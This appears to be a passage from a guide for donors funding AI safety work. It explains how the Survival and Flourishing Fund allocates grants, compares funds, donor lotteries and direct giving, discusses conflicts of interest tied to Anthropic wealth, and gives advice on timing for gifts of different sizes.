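Each recommender then describes how much good more money would do at each applicant and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), software allocates money for each recommender in turn, always to the applicant that the recommender currently values most.

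Suppose two recommenders, Carla and Dev, each have $300,000 to allocate among three applicants. The invented numbers in the table show how much each recommender values an applicant's first, second and third $100,000.

| Applicant | Carla's values | Dev's values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 6, 2 | 4, 3, 1 | $200,000 |
| Training course | 7, 5, 3 | 6, 2, 1 | $100,000 |
| Campaign | 1, 0, 0 | 9, 8, 5 | $300,000 |

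The software starts with Carla and gives $100,000 to the research group, which she values at 10. Dev's first $100,000 goes to the campaign, which Dev values at 9. Carla values a second payment to the research group at only 6, so her next $100,000 goes to the training course, which she values at 7. Dev's next $100,000 goes to the campaign again, now valued at 8. In the last round, Carla's money goes to the research group again, valued at 6, and Dev's goes to the campaign, valued at 5.

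The campaign gets the most money even though Carla thinks it is almost worthless. If the software had averaged the two sets of values and funded the highest averages, each applicant would have received $200,000. The fund intends this result. It would generally rather fund a project that excites at least one recommender than one that everyone quite likes.

These first results are provisional, because the recommenders then meet, vote on which applications to discuss, and can change the values they assigned until the end of the last meeting. Meanwhile, the funder judges the recommenders in a similar way, deciding how much to trust each one and at what amount to stop giving them money to allocate. If the funder in the example gave Carla $500,000 to allocate and Dev $100,000, the training course would get $300,000, the research group $200,000 and the campaign $100,000.

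The funder can still overrule the result. In late 2023, the process recommended $223,000 for a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but Tallinn had already decided to give the group $1 million.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process led to recommendations worth $34.33 million, about 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The fund had three panels of recommenders that year, and the results show how much a grant can depend on who reads the application. Of the $1.61 million due to MIRI, $1.56 million came from the three-person panel concerned with freedom. That panel was also the source of all $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, while all $289,000 for MATS came from the main panel.

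A panel may have given a group zero because its members thought the group already had enough from the other panels, not because they disliked it.

The freedom panel also had far more influence than planned. The fund had expected the panel to recommend $2 million to $4 million in total, but it recommended $14.0 million, or about $4.7 million per member. The main panel's six members recommended $15.0 million, or about $2.5 million each. Presumably Tallinn trusted the freedom panel's choices more than the original budget implied.

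Recommenders make all these decisions in limited time. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that recommenders in 2026 had more than 200 applications to consider and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the round. That averages about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz, a recommender for the fourth time, has sometimes spent several times the expected 30 hours. He still felt short of time and thought the process was clearly breaking down under the number of applications, though his overall opinion of it remained positive.

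Small donors can't take part in the process, but they can read its recommendations and use its matching pledges. About $9.7 million of the 2025 total, including $1.39 million of MIRI's share, was money that Tallinn would pay only if other people gave too. A gift to MIRI could therefore have brought in some of Tallinn's money, unless other donors were going to use up the whole pledge anyway.

### Lightcone Commons opens the process to other donors

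Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, is now offering the same method to other funders. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced quarterly funding rounds, with the first recommendations due around 22 October 2026. He wants participants who think they may well give at least $50,000 in a round. They can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money.

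A participant can follow evaluators, choose projects directly, or bring in their own evaluator. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for someone who needs to decide which evaluators to trust, and about 50 for someone who wants to choose projects. A funder who already has an evaluator they trust might need only two or three hours.

Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a donor with $50,000 and a foundation with $10 million both want to give a charity $100,000. The donor pays about $500 and the foundation pays the rest. The donor can then spend almost all of the $50,000 on projects the foundation values less, so a small donor should give the most weight to evaluators who disagree with the big funders.

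The platform charges a fee of 5% on top of the grants. The evaluator whose advice the funder followed receives 2% of the grant amount out of that fee, so an evaluator who directs $5 million would earn $100,000. This payment may attract good people, but it also gives them a reason to court funders and no reason to advise anyone to wait. Mowshowitz, who recommends the platform warmly, is one of its first evaluators.

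He does give a good reason for one of the new platform's changes. Its evaluators can ignore applications outside their field, whereas the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects its recommenders to look at every application.

The table compares the main options open to new donors.

| Option | Who decides | What outsiders can read | Minimum gift | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | A small full-time team | A grants database and, in future, quarterly reports | None | No record yet |
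| Longview | Its staff, together with the donor if the donor takes advice | The questions it asks applicants | None for its public fund, $100,000 a year for advice | The public fund avoids work that is hard to explain |
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | Many of its grants and some of its criteria | $250,000 a year | The same people already direct much of the field's money |
| Manifund regrantors | One person for each budget | Each gift, sometimes with reasons | None for a donor who copies them | One person's knowledge and contacts |
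| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators chosen by the donor | The final recommendations | About $50,000 a round | Fees, and a short history |

### Does anyone recommend a fund?

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, evaluates funds and charity evaluators instead of individual charities. In 2023 it recommended two funds to donors concerned about catastrophic risks, the LTFF and Longview's public fund. The LTFF has since closed and its successor has a different team, so that recommendation has lapsed. The recommendation of Longview's fund is based on a three-year-old evaluation that predates much of the current field.

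Even a new evaluation could assess little more than whether a fund's managers reason carefully, handle conflicts of interest and stick to the fund's stated purpose. Because a recommendation would rest mostly on a judgement about those managers, it would no longer hold once they left.

A small part of the 2025 S-Process may be the closest thing to a collective verdict on individual charities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund created an artificial recommender by averaging the values of all the real ones, weighted equally. Its recommendations came to $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. The largest amounts were $676,000 for FAR AI, $431,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $402,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, while MIRI got nothing from it.

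Those three names are a reasonable place to start for a donor who wants a safe choice. But they reflect the combined opinion of twelve people advising one funder, more than a year ago, on where money was needed after the other recommenders had taken their turns. Averaging their opinions also hides the disagreements that matter most to donors with strong views about what will work.

### The case for deferring

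EA Funds argues that most individual donors will achieve more through a fund than by choosing charities themselves. People who give alone mostly hear about groups with publicity staff and good connections, which tend to be the groups that need more money least. A fund's team can compare thousands of applications, learn how earlier grants turned out, and ask other funders what they plan to support. EA Funds made this argument while asking for donations, but it concedes that some well-informed donors may find better opportunities than a fund would.

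The argument is strongest when the choice depends on facts that charities and funders don't publish. Someone who has spoken to a founder's former colleagues, or who knows why another funder rejected the charity, can avoid mistakes that reading alone wouldn't prevent.

The case for deferring to a fund is weaker on questions of strategy. Private references may show that a campaigner is competent, but they can't settle whether governments will agree to pause AI development. A donor who defers to the fund on both competence and strategy is relying on its political views as well as its information.

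It is also unclear how much grantmaking experience helps. The LTFF manager who announced the fund's closure doesn't think a shortage of evaluators' hours is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. The manager would rather see people get better at noticing important ideas that others underrate, and thinks grantmakers learn little of this skill from reading applications all day. Lundin's full-time team will partly test that view.

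### Whose money is behind the alternatives?

Benjamin Todd estimated in 2024 that more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, and he thought many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. If Good Ventures' advisers at Coefficient Giving misjudge a kind of work, the whole field may neglect it. A new donor who defers to Coefficient Giving could make this worse, unless the money goes to work Good Ventures doesn't fund.

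The alternatives overlap in their funding. Habryka listed about $24 million in tentative commitments for the first round of Lightcone Commons. About $10 million was from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million was from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures. These two donors account for more than 60% of the total. The LTFF and the ARM Fund planned to add about $2 million each.

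Tallinn's money also reaches the organisations that run these funds. In late 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that he give $564,000 to the LTFF. In 2025 it recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lightcone Commons, and $117,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses the Transformative AI Fund. A donor who split a gift among several of these funds would get fewer independent opinions than there are funds.

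The same people are also involved in several of these funding programmes. Habryka helped design the S-Process, managed grants at the LTFF and now selects the evaluators for Lightcone Commons, except those funders bring themselves. When the LTFF's managers decided to send most of its remaining money through his platform, Lightcone waived its fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. A reader of *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* replied that fees were a smaller problem than personal ties, because in such a small field many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of those allocating the money. The reader thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

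The 2025 S-Process shows why such ties are hard to judge from outside. Two of the six people on its main panel, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI, which was due $1.61 million, one of the largest grants of the round. But only $46,000 of that came from their panel. Readers can't tell from the published amounts whether the two stayed out of the discussion, or how much their colleagues' opinion of them affected the rest of the grant.

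A donor can reduce the problem by bringing an evaluator from outside these circles. Lightcone Commons allows this, and no participant can veto another's grants. But an outsider will know less about the applicants and will probably ask the insiders about them.

### Donors paid in AI company stock

The new money from Anthropic could make the field less dependent on Good Ventures, but the donors may not want to fund the company's critics. Transformer quotes a forum user's prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to the article, PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable, another campaign group, are likely to receive little of the money.

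Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly alleged that Coefficient Giving doesn't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving and Anthropic do have close personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company.

None of this shows that Anthropic's interests influenced a decision about PauseAI US. Coefficient Giving's staff might think that a pause is unattainable or harmful, or that other groups would campaign for it better. Foundations also face legal limits on paying for lobbying. Elmore has an interest too, since her group would have received the money. An outside donor can't tell a biased refusal from an honest one without seeing the reasons, which is another argument for publishing them.

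Tallinn's record is some evidence that an investor in Anthropic can still fund its critics. He led the company's first big funding round in 2021. Two years later, the list published by the Survival and Flourishing Fund included $88,900 of his money for Elmore's campaign for a moratorium on AI and $20,000 for PauseAI. The $1.61 million for MIRI, which wants development of the most advanced AI to stop, followed in 2025. These grants are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors will support only research that is harmless to their companies, though they don't prove that he was unbiased. Anthropic employees may find it harder to fund such campaigns, which oppose their colleagues' work and could reduce their own wealth.

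Charities that check AI companies' safety claims face a similar problem. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. A group such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, could hold no Anthropic shares and still get much of its budget from people who do. Giving through a fund with many other donors would weaken the link between an employee's gift and the company, but the fund's managers would still know where much of the fund's money came from.

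## How can a donor choose with the money and time available?

A donor can hand the choice to a fund in five minutes or work on it for months. AISafety.com's *Donation guide* (2025), last updated on 12 June 2025, sorts its advice by the size of the gift and the hours the donor has. For gifts of up to $1,000, it suggests:

- With less than an hour, give to a fund such as the ARM Fund or enter a donor lottery.
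- With up to 50 hours, look for a project on a site such as Manifund, or let a trusted acquaintance choose. A fund or a lottery is still a reasonable choice.
- With an ongoing commitment, study the problem, get involved in the field and fund the people who seem to do the best work.
- As a major focus, also consider spending the money on working on the problem oneself.

The guide's argument for studying more is that big grantmakers have little time for each dollar and may miss things. Julian Hazell roughly estimates that a full-time grantmaker directs $9,000 to $18,000 per hour worked. A donor who spends ten hours on a $1,000 gift spends about 90 to 180 times as long on each dollar, though with far less background knowledge.

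Parts of the guide are out of date. It calls AI safety "funding-limited at the moment", but a year later the largest funder complained that it couldn't spend its money fast enough. It also recommends a donor lottery at every level of effort, although Giving What We Can had run its last one that January.

### Donor lotteries

In a donor lottery, people swap a small gift for a chance to direct a large one. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 5% chance of deciding where all of it goes, so the expected sum they direct is still $5,000.

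A donor lottery saves research time. If twenty people each gave $5,000 and spent 50 hours choosing a charity, they would spend 1,000 hours in total. In a lottery, only the winner has to research where the whole pot should go, so the group spends 50 hours, or an average of 2.5 hours per donor.

Deere and Vollmer (2020), in *Why you should give to a donor lottery this Giving Season*, add that a winner can fund things a small donor can't, such as a new charity's first year. They suggest choosing a pot that gives a 1% to 30% chance of winning. It doesn't matter whether the other entrants have good judgement, because a guarantor covers the pot and each donor's odds depend only on their own contribution. Deere and Vollmer concede that losing feels less satisfying than giving, and advise people to keep giving some money directly.

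Adam Gleave won $100,000 in the lottery in 2017 and split it between four organisations, including AI Impacts and ALLFED. He later joined the committee of the Long-Term Future Fund, so the lottery may also have helped train him as a grantmaker.

*Donor lotteries aren't worth the effort* argues that such cases are rare. Its author says that winners hardly ever publish their reasoning, and that a lottery picks its evaluator at random while a fund picks for skill. The author would be surprised if a random winner beat a fund manager after 40 hours of research. Doing so might take 500 hours, which seems too many for a pot of $100,000 to $200,000.

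If an hour of the winner's time is worth $50 (an invented figure), 500 hours cost $25,000. To cover that cost, the research has to improve a $100,000 gift by 25%, or a $200,000 gift by 12.5%. Deere and Vollmer guess that finding a better organisation within the same field might do about 25% more good, so the research would only break even on the smaller gift. A commenter replied that the winner doesn't have to beat anyone, because a donor who plans to spend a day choosing can enter a lottery, spend that day only after winning, and still hand the money to a fund. This argument seems right for donors who would otherwise do their own research, but it gives donors who would have picked a fund in five minutes little reason to enter.

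Few people used the lotteries. Giving What We Can's *GWWC is retiring 10 initiatives* (2025) reports 16 lotteries since 2018, with $4.7 million in total winnings. In the last one, according to Giving What We Can, 21 donors put in $108,577.65, and one of them won the right to direct $200,000. The average entry was about $5,200, which gave a 2.6% chance of winning. When it announced that it was closing the lotteries, Giving What We Can was in early talks about handing them over, but no successor appears to have opened.

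Donors could still arrange a lottery privately. A donor with $5,000 could pay it into a wealthier friend's donor-advised fund, and a random draw would give the donor a 5% chance of recommending where $100,000 from the fund goes. The donor would need to trust the friend and check the rules that apply to the fund.

### How one donor decides in public

Michael Dickens's annual posts are the most detailed public example of an individual donor choosing AI safety charities. In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, he assumes that misaligned AI is the biggest existential risk and that policy and advocacy are much more neglected than technical research. He puts the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. On that basis, he looks for groups working towards a global ban on superintelligent AI.

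He would have preferred to defer to a grantmaker but found none he trusted enough. The Survival and Flourishing Fund came closest, and he used its list of grantees with room for more funding. The table shows how his views of some organisations changed.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | First choice, $30,000 | First choice, $40,000 | Protests and letter campaigns that few others run |
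| MIRI | Finalist | Finalist, somewhat higher | A successful book launch, and ten years of liking its work |
| Palisade Research | Finalist | Finalist | Demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers |
| AI Safety and Governance Fund | Finalist | No further gift | Less sure about its new chatbot project |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Worth funding with more money | Somewhat higher | Its articles reach readers outside the Netherlands |
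| ControlAI | Worth funding with more money | Tentative favourite among groups without tax relief | Expanded from Britain to the United States |

In 2024 he had only vague arguments that protests work, but in 2025 he reviewed the strongest studies he could find and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help. Those studies covered nationwide movements, though, and he found no good evidence on small protests like PauseAI US's. He also came to think the group's letter-writing campaigns might be its most important work.

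One reader of the 2024 post thought it bizarre that Dickens, as a rule of thumb, avoided groups that Open Philanthropy had funded. Dickens replied that he treated such a grant as weak to moderate evidence against a group, and ignored it once he had looked at what the group did. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had just recommended a grant to Palisade, one of Dickens's five finalists.

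The head of the AI Safety and Governance Fund raised a more serious objection to Dickens's first choice, PauseAI US, saying that it was likely to do more harm than good and accusing it of misleading people about the reason for a protest at OpenAI. Dickens had read an earlier exchange about the protest and considered the issue less serious. He judged PauseAI US less competent than an ideal protest organisation but better than most that could exist. The critic's fund was competing for the same donations, but the complaint was specific enough for a donor to check with people who were at the protest.

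Others said that policy groups do much of their work in private and that Dickens should have let the charities check his notes before he published them. He had reviewed 28 organisations and thought writing to them all would take too long. He wrongly wrote that MIRI had no plans to target policymakers, which MIRI corrected in the comments, and he probably misdescribed the Centre for the Governance of AI too. A donor choosing between three charities can avoid this kind of mistake by emailing each one.

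Publishing also influenced another donor's giving. A reader of the 2025 post had given almost $30,000 over the previous year, 70% of it to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade, and said that Dickens's posts had inspired much of that giving.

### A procedure for giving directly

A donor who wants to choose a charity without writing a long report could work through these steps:

1. Write down the worldview behind the gift in a few sentences, including when powerful AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what might help.
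2. Pick one subfield that fits, and list three to five groups in it.
3. Ask each group how many months its money will last, where else it has applied, who refused and why, and what it would do with this gift that it couldn't do otherwise.
4. Ask an informed outsider for the strongest reason not to give. A former employee or a researcher at another group is better than a referee chosen by the charity.
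5. Check conflicts of interest and tax status.
6. Set a deadline, and choose a fund in advance as the fallback.
7. Record a prediction and a date for checking it.

For the second step, *A case for donating to AI risk reduction* describes smaller donors as having an advantage in filling the gaps that large funders leave and in making political donations, which the law limits in size. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI regulation, told Dickens that its political action committee depends on small donors even if the organisation as a whole is well funded.

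The third step may fail, as it did when Palisade didn't answer Dickens's emails about its finances. He could still learn something from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had listed Palisade as able to use more money and offered to match up to $900,000 of donations to it in 2025. A donor without another source like this might reasonably move on to a group that replies.

Conflicts of interest can affect the outsider's advice as well as the charity's claims. A reader of Dickens's 2025 post asked how far to trust opinions about AI from people with much of their money in technology shares. The reader had about 15% of their savings in such shares and admitted sometimes cheering for the AI boom. Donors can fairly ask an adviser about such conflicts.

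Tax relief depends on the donor's country and on which organisation handles the donation. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from advanced AI, takes donations through Giving What We Can. According to the centre's *Donate* page, Gift Aid adds 25% to British donations made this way, and donors in the United States and the Netherlands can deduct theirs. Donors elsewhere get no relief this way, but Germans and Swiss giving more than €20,000 can use Effektiv Spenden instead.

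Tax relief can be large enough to change a donor's choice. Suppose an American saves 24 cents in tax on each dollar given to an ordinary charity. Giving that charity $1,316 then costs the donor as much as giving $1,000 to a group without tax relief, such as ControlAI. ControlAI would have to do about 32% more good per dollar to be the better choice. Dickens also keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, which can't give to political groups, so he chooses among those groups separately.

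For the last step, Jeff Kaufman's posts about his household finances are a useful model. In 2024 he wrote down what he expected to report in 2026, and in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* he marked what he had got right. A donor might write that a charity has a 70% chance of hiring a second lobbyist by December 2027. Making a prediction about the runner-up also helps. If both charities do well, the donor has learned that the field had money or luck that year, but little about their own ability to choose.

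### $2,000 and one hour

A donor giving $2,000 should normally give to a fund. If their time is worth $50 an hour, one hour of research costs 2.5% of the gift, and a 40-hour week costs as much as the gift itself.

An hour is enough to read a few recent grants from two funds, check who legally receives the money and make the payment. The ARM Fund suits someone who liked the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, because some of the same people choose the ARM Fund's grants. The Transformative AI Fund suits someone who prefers a full-time team and doesn't mind that the fund has no track record yet. The difference between the funds is probably too small to justify spending a second hour comparing them.

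A strong view about strategy would change the choice. A donor who is already convinced that AI development has to stop may agree with few of a general fund's grants. They could give the $2,000 to PauseAI US and spend the hour looking for the best criticism of that group. Personal knowledge is also a good reason to give directly. If a former colleague is starting a safety project and needs $2,000 for equipment, the donor may know more about that person than any grantmaker does. A donor who knows someone well informed can also let that person choose, as the AISafety.com guide suggests.

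### $50,000 and 40 hours

Forty hours of research at $50 an hour cost $2,000, so the research pays for itself if it makes a $50,000 gift at least 4% more effective. The donor might spend ten hours narrowing the field to three groups, twenty reading their work and talking to their staff, eight talking to outsiders, and two writing down the decision.

Mowshowitz's 2025 list (posted as thezvi) is a good starting point for finding charities, though it is a year old. He tells readers they don't need his approval to give to a charity he left out, especially an obscure one.

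Suppose the donor thinks governments will act on AI only under public pressure, and shortlists PauseAI US, ControlAI and MIRI. If the money is already in a donor-advised fund, ControlAI is not an option. PauseAI US was seeking $450,000 in the summer of 2026, so $50,000 would cover about a ninth of it. The donor should ask the group how much it has raised since then and what it would cut if the rest didn't arrive. The donor should also ask a former volunteer about the protest complaint. If the answers are good, the donor gives PauseAI US the full amount. If the former volunteer describes a pattern of misleading people, the donor gives the money to MIRI instead, provided MIRI can say what the extra money would pay for.

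A donor who favours technical work would have a different shortlist. AI Safety Camp asked for $50,000 that summer, and this donor could have given the full amount. But another donor may have funded it first, which this donor could check with one email.

The donor should stop early if they find no group in the first ten hours that seems clearly better than a fund. The $50,000 is also roughly the minimum for Lightcone Commons, where choosing whom to follow takes about ten hours. Making that choice is a better use of the time for someone who finds it easier to judge people's reasoning than to judge charities. A donor who expects to give $50,000 every year has more reason to keep researching, because much of what they learn will still be useful next time.

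### $1 million and paid help

A donor with this much to give can get free advice from Longview and Coefficient Giving. Because Coefficient Giving already directs much of the field's money, the donor might also pay someone independent to look for opportunities it has missed or rejected.

Green-Lowe estimated that hiring an analyst for three months would cost about $50,000. That leaves $950,000 to give, which has to do 5.3% more good per dollar to make up for the fee. A fixed fee is better than a percentage of the grants because the analyst then loses nothing by advising the donor to wait. The contract could also require a written case against each recommendation and the names of everyone consulted. If Longview and the analyst recommend the same group after talking to the same three people, the donor hasn't gained an independent second opinion for the extra money.

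A gift of this size can be too large for a small organisation to use well. PauseAI US would have more than twice what it asked for, and might hire staff it couldn't keep when the money ran out. The donor could instead make three or four grants of $150,000 to $250,000, with a second payment after a year, and keep $200,000 for whichever of them turns out to need it. Multi-year promises help a charity recruit, but they commit the donor to a plan that may make no sense in 2028. A reasonable compromise is to promise a second year's funding unless the group abandons the work or loses the people who made it worth funding.

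A donor whose million came from Anthropic shares has a reason to avoid the company's critics, perhaps without noticing, and should pick an analyst with no ties to AI companies. A donor who already has a clear view and good contacts may not need an analyst. If the donor is willing to publish the analyst's report, with sensitive passages removed, it might be worth paying for even if it doesn't change this gift, because smaller donors could use it too.

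### Give now or wait?

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued for giving before Anthropic's employees could. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. Giving it all now instead of half in each year raises this year's budget by $100,000, or 9%, while the same $100,000 would raise next year's by only 1%.

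If each percentage increase in a charity's budget does about the same amount of good, the $100,000 would have to grow to roughly $900,000 within the year to do as much good later, and no sensible investment offers that return. But the result depends on how sharply funding rises. If other donors have already increased their giving to $5 million this year, the $100,000 would add about 2% to the budget now or 1% later, so waiting seems to sacrifice much less good.

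Kaufman thought early money was especially valuable when it helped an organisation prepare for later money, because programmes take time to grow. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* cites an estimate of $50 billion a year in giving, across all causes, from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* expects charities to struggle to absorb that much and advises them to prepare a credible plan for growth. So a gift in December 2026 might do more by paying for a group's first operations manager than by funding another research project.

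Kaufman and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income. He thinks savings will be mostly useless if AI goes very badly and unnecessary if it goes very well, so they matter only if the world stays fairly normal. This argument is weaker for people with less to fall back on. Kaufman calculates that he would still have about $1 million after paying off his house, and he advises donors not to give so much that they would be destitute if they turned out to be wrong.

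MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate?*, asks whether a donor would do more good by saving and giving a larger sum later, or by borrowing to give more now. Investment returns are one reason to save, but in AI safety a better reason is that donors will soon know more. By late 2027, the Transformative AI Fund should have published several reports, and it should be clearer which groups the Anthropic donors have left short of money. A donor who waits may also be able to fund a better project that doesn't exist yet.

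Kaufman said he might be wrong if Anthropic failed, its share sale took a long time, or its employees wanted to fund different things. The sale has now happened, earlier than the June 2027 date forecast on a prediction market and at about five times the $300 billion valuation he mentioned. The employees' preferences still matter. If they are unlikely to support PauseAI US, its budget may be no larger next year, and a gift made then would be worth nearly as much as one made now. The case for giving soon is strongest for groups the new donors will probably like, such as established research and training organisations. For campaign groups, the timing depends more on whether a bill or an election is close.

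The rules on selling shares suggest how long the early period might last. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, most have to schedule their sales in advance, and many must then wait 60 days.

Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, written before the final price was set, lists more release dates from the prospectus. The largest release, of up to 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, so by mid-May at the latest. The founders can transfer up to 29% of their holdings then, and most of the rest up to six months later. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports a smaller release for minor shareholders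 from 15 December 2026. It is unclear from the reports how much of that belongs to employees.

In December 2026, most of the pledged money still can't be donated, and a gift made now will probably reach a charity at least five months before the bulk of it. The gap may be longer, since new donors need time to choose. Someone with $2,000 has little to gain from waiting. Someone with $1 million could give a few hundred thousand dollars now to groups that need to grow before the summer, and decide about the rest once the first employees' grants are public. An American who needs the tax deduction this year but hasn't finished the research can put the money in a donor-advised fund by 31 December, preferably with a date set for paying it out.
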